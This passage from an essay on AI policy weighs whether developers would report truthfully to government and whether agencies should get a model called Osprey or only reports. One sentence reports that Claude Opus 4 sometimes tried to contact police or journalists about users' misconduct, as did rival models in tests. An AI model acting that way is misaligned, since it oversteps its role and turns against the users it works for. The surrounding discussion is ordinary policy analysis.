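They also disagree about whether companies would report truthfully. Egan and colleagues give examples of how openness can hurt a developer. Anthropic was criticised after disclosing that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to contact the police or journalists about users' misconduct, although later tests found similar behaviour in rival models. Another developer's lawyers reportedly advised it not to work with the government to assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because of possible liability. Both cases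 show why an honest developer might disclose less in future. Legal protection for honest reports and outside checks on the records would address that problem more directly than spying.

People who agree on all of this may still disagree about how far to trust the government, which depends partly on what the government receives. An official could use a report on Osprey to put pressure on Larkfield, but not to break into a foreign network. The NSA could break into one with a copy of the model. Someone who distrusts the government could therefore support compulsory reports but oppose giving the NSA access to Osprey.
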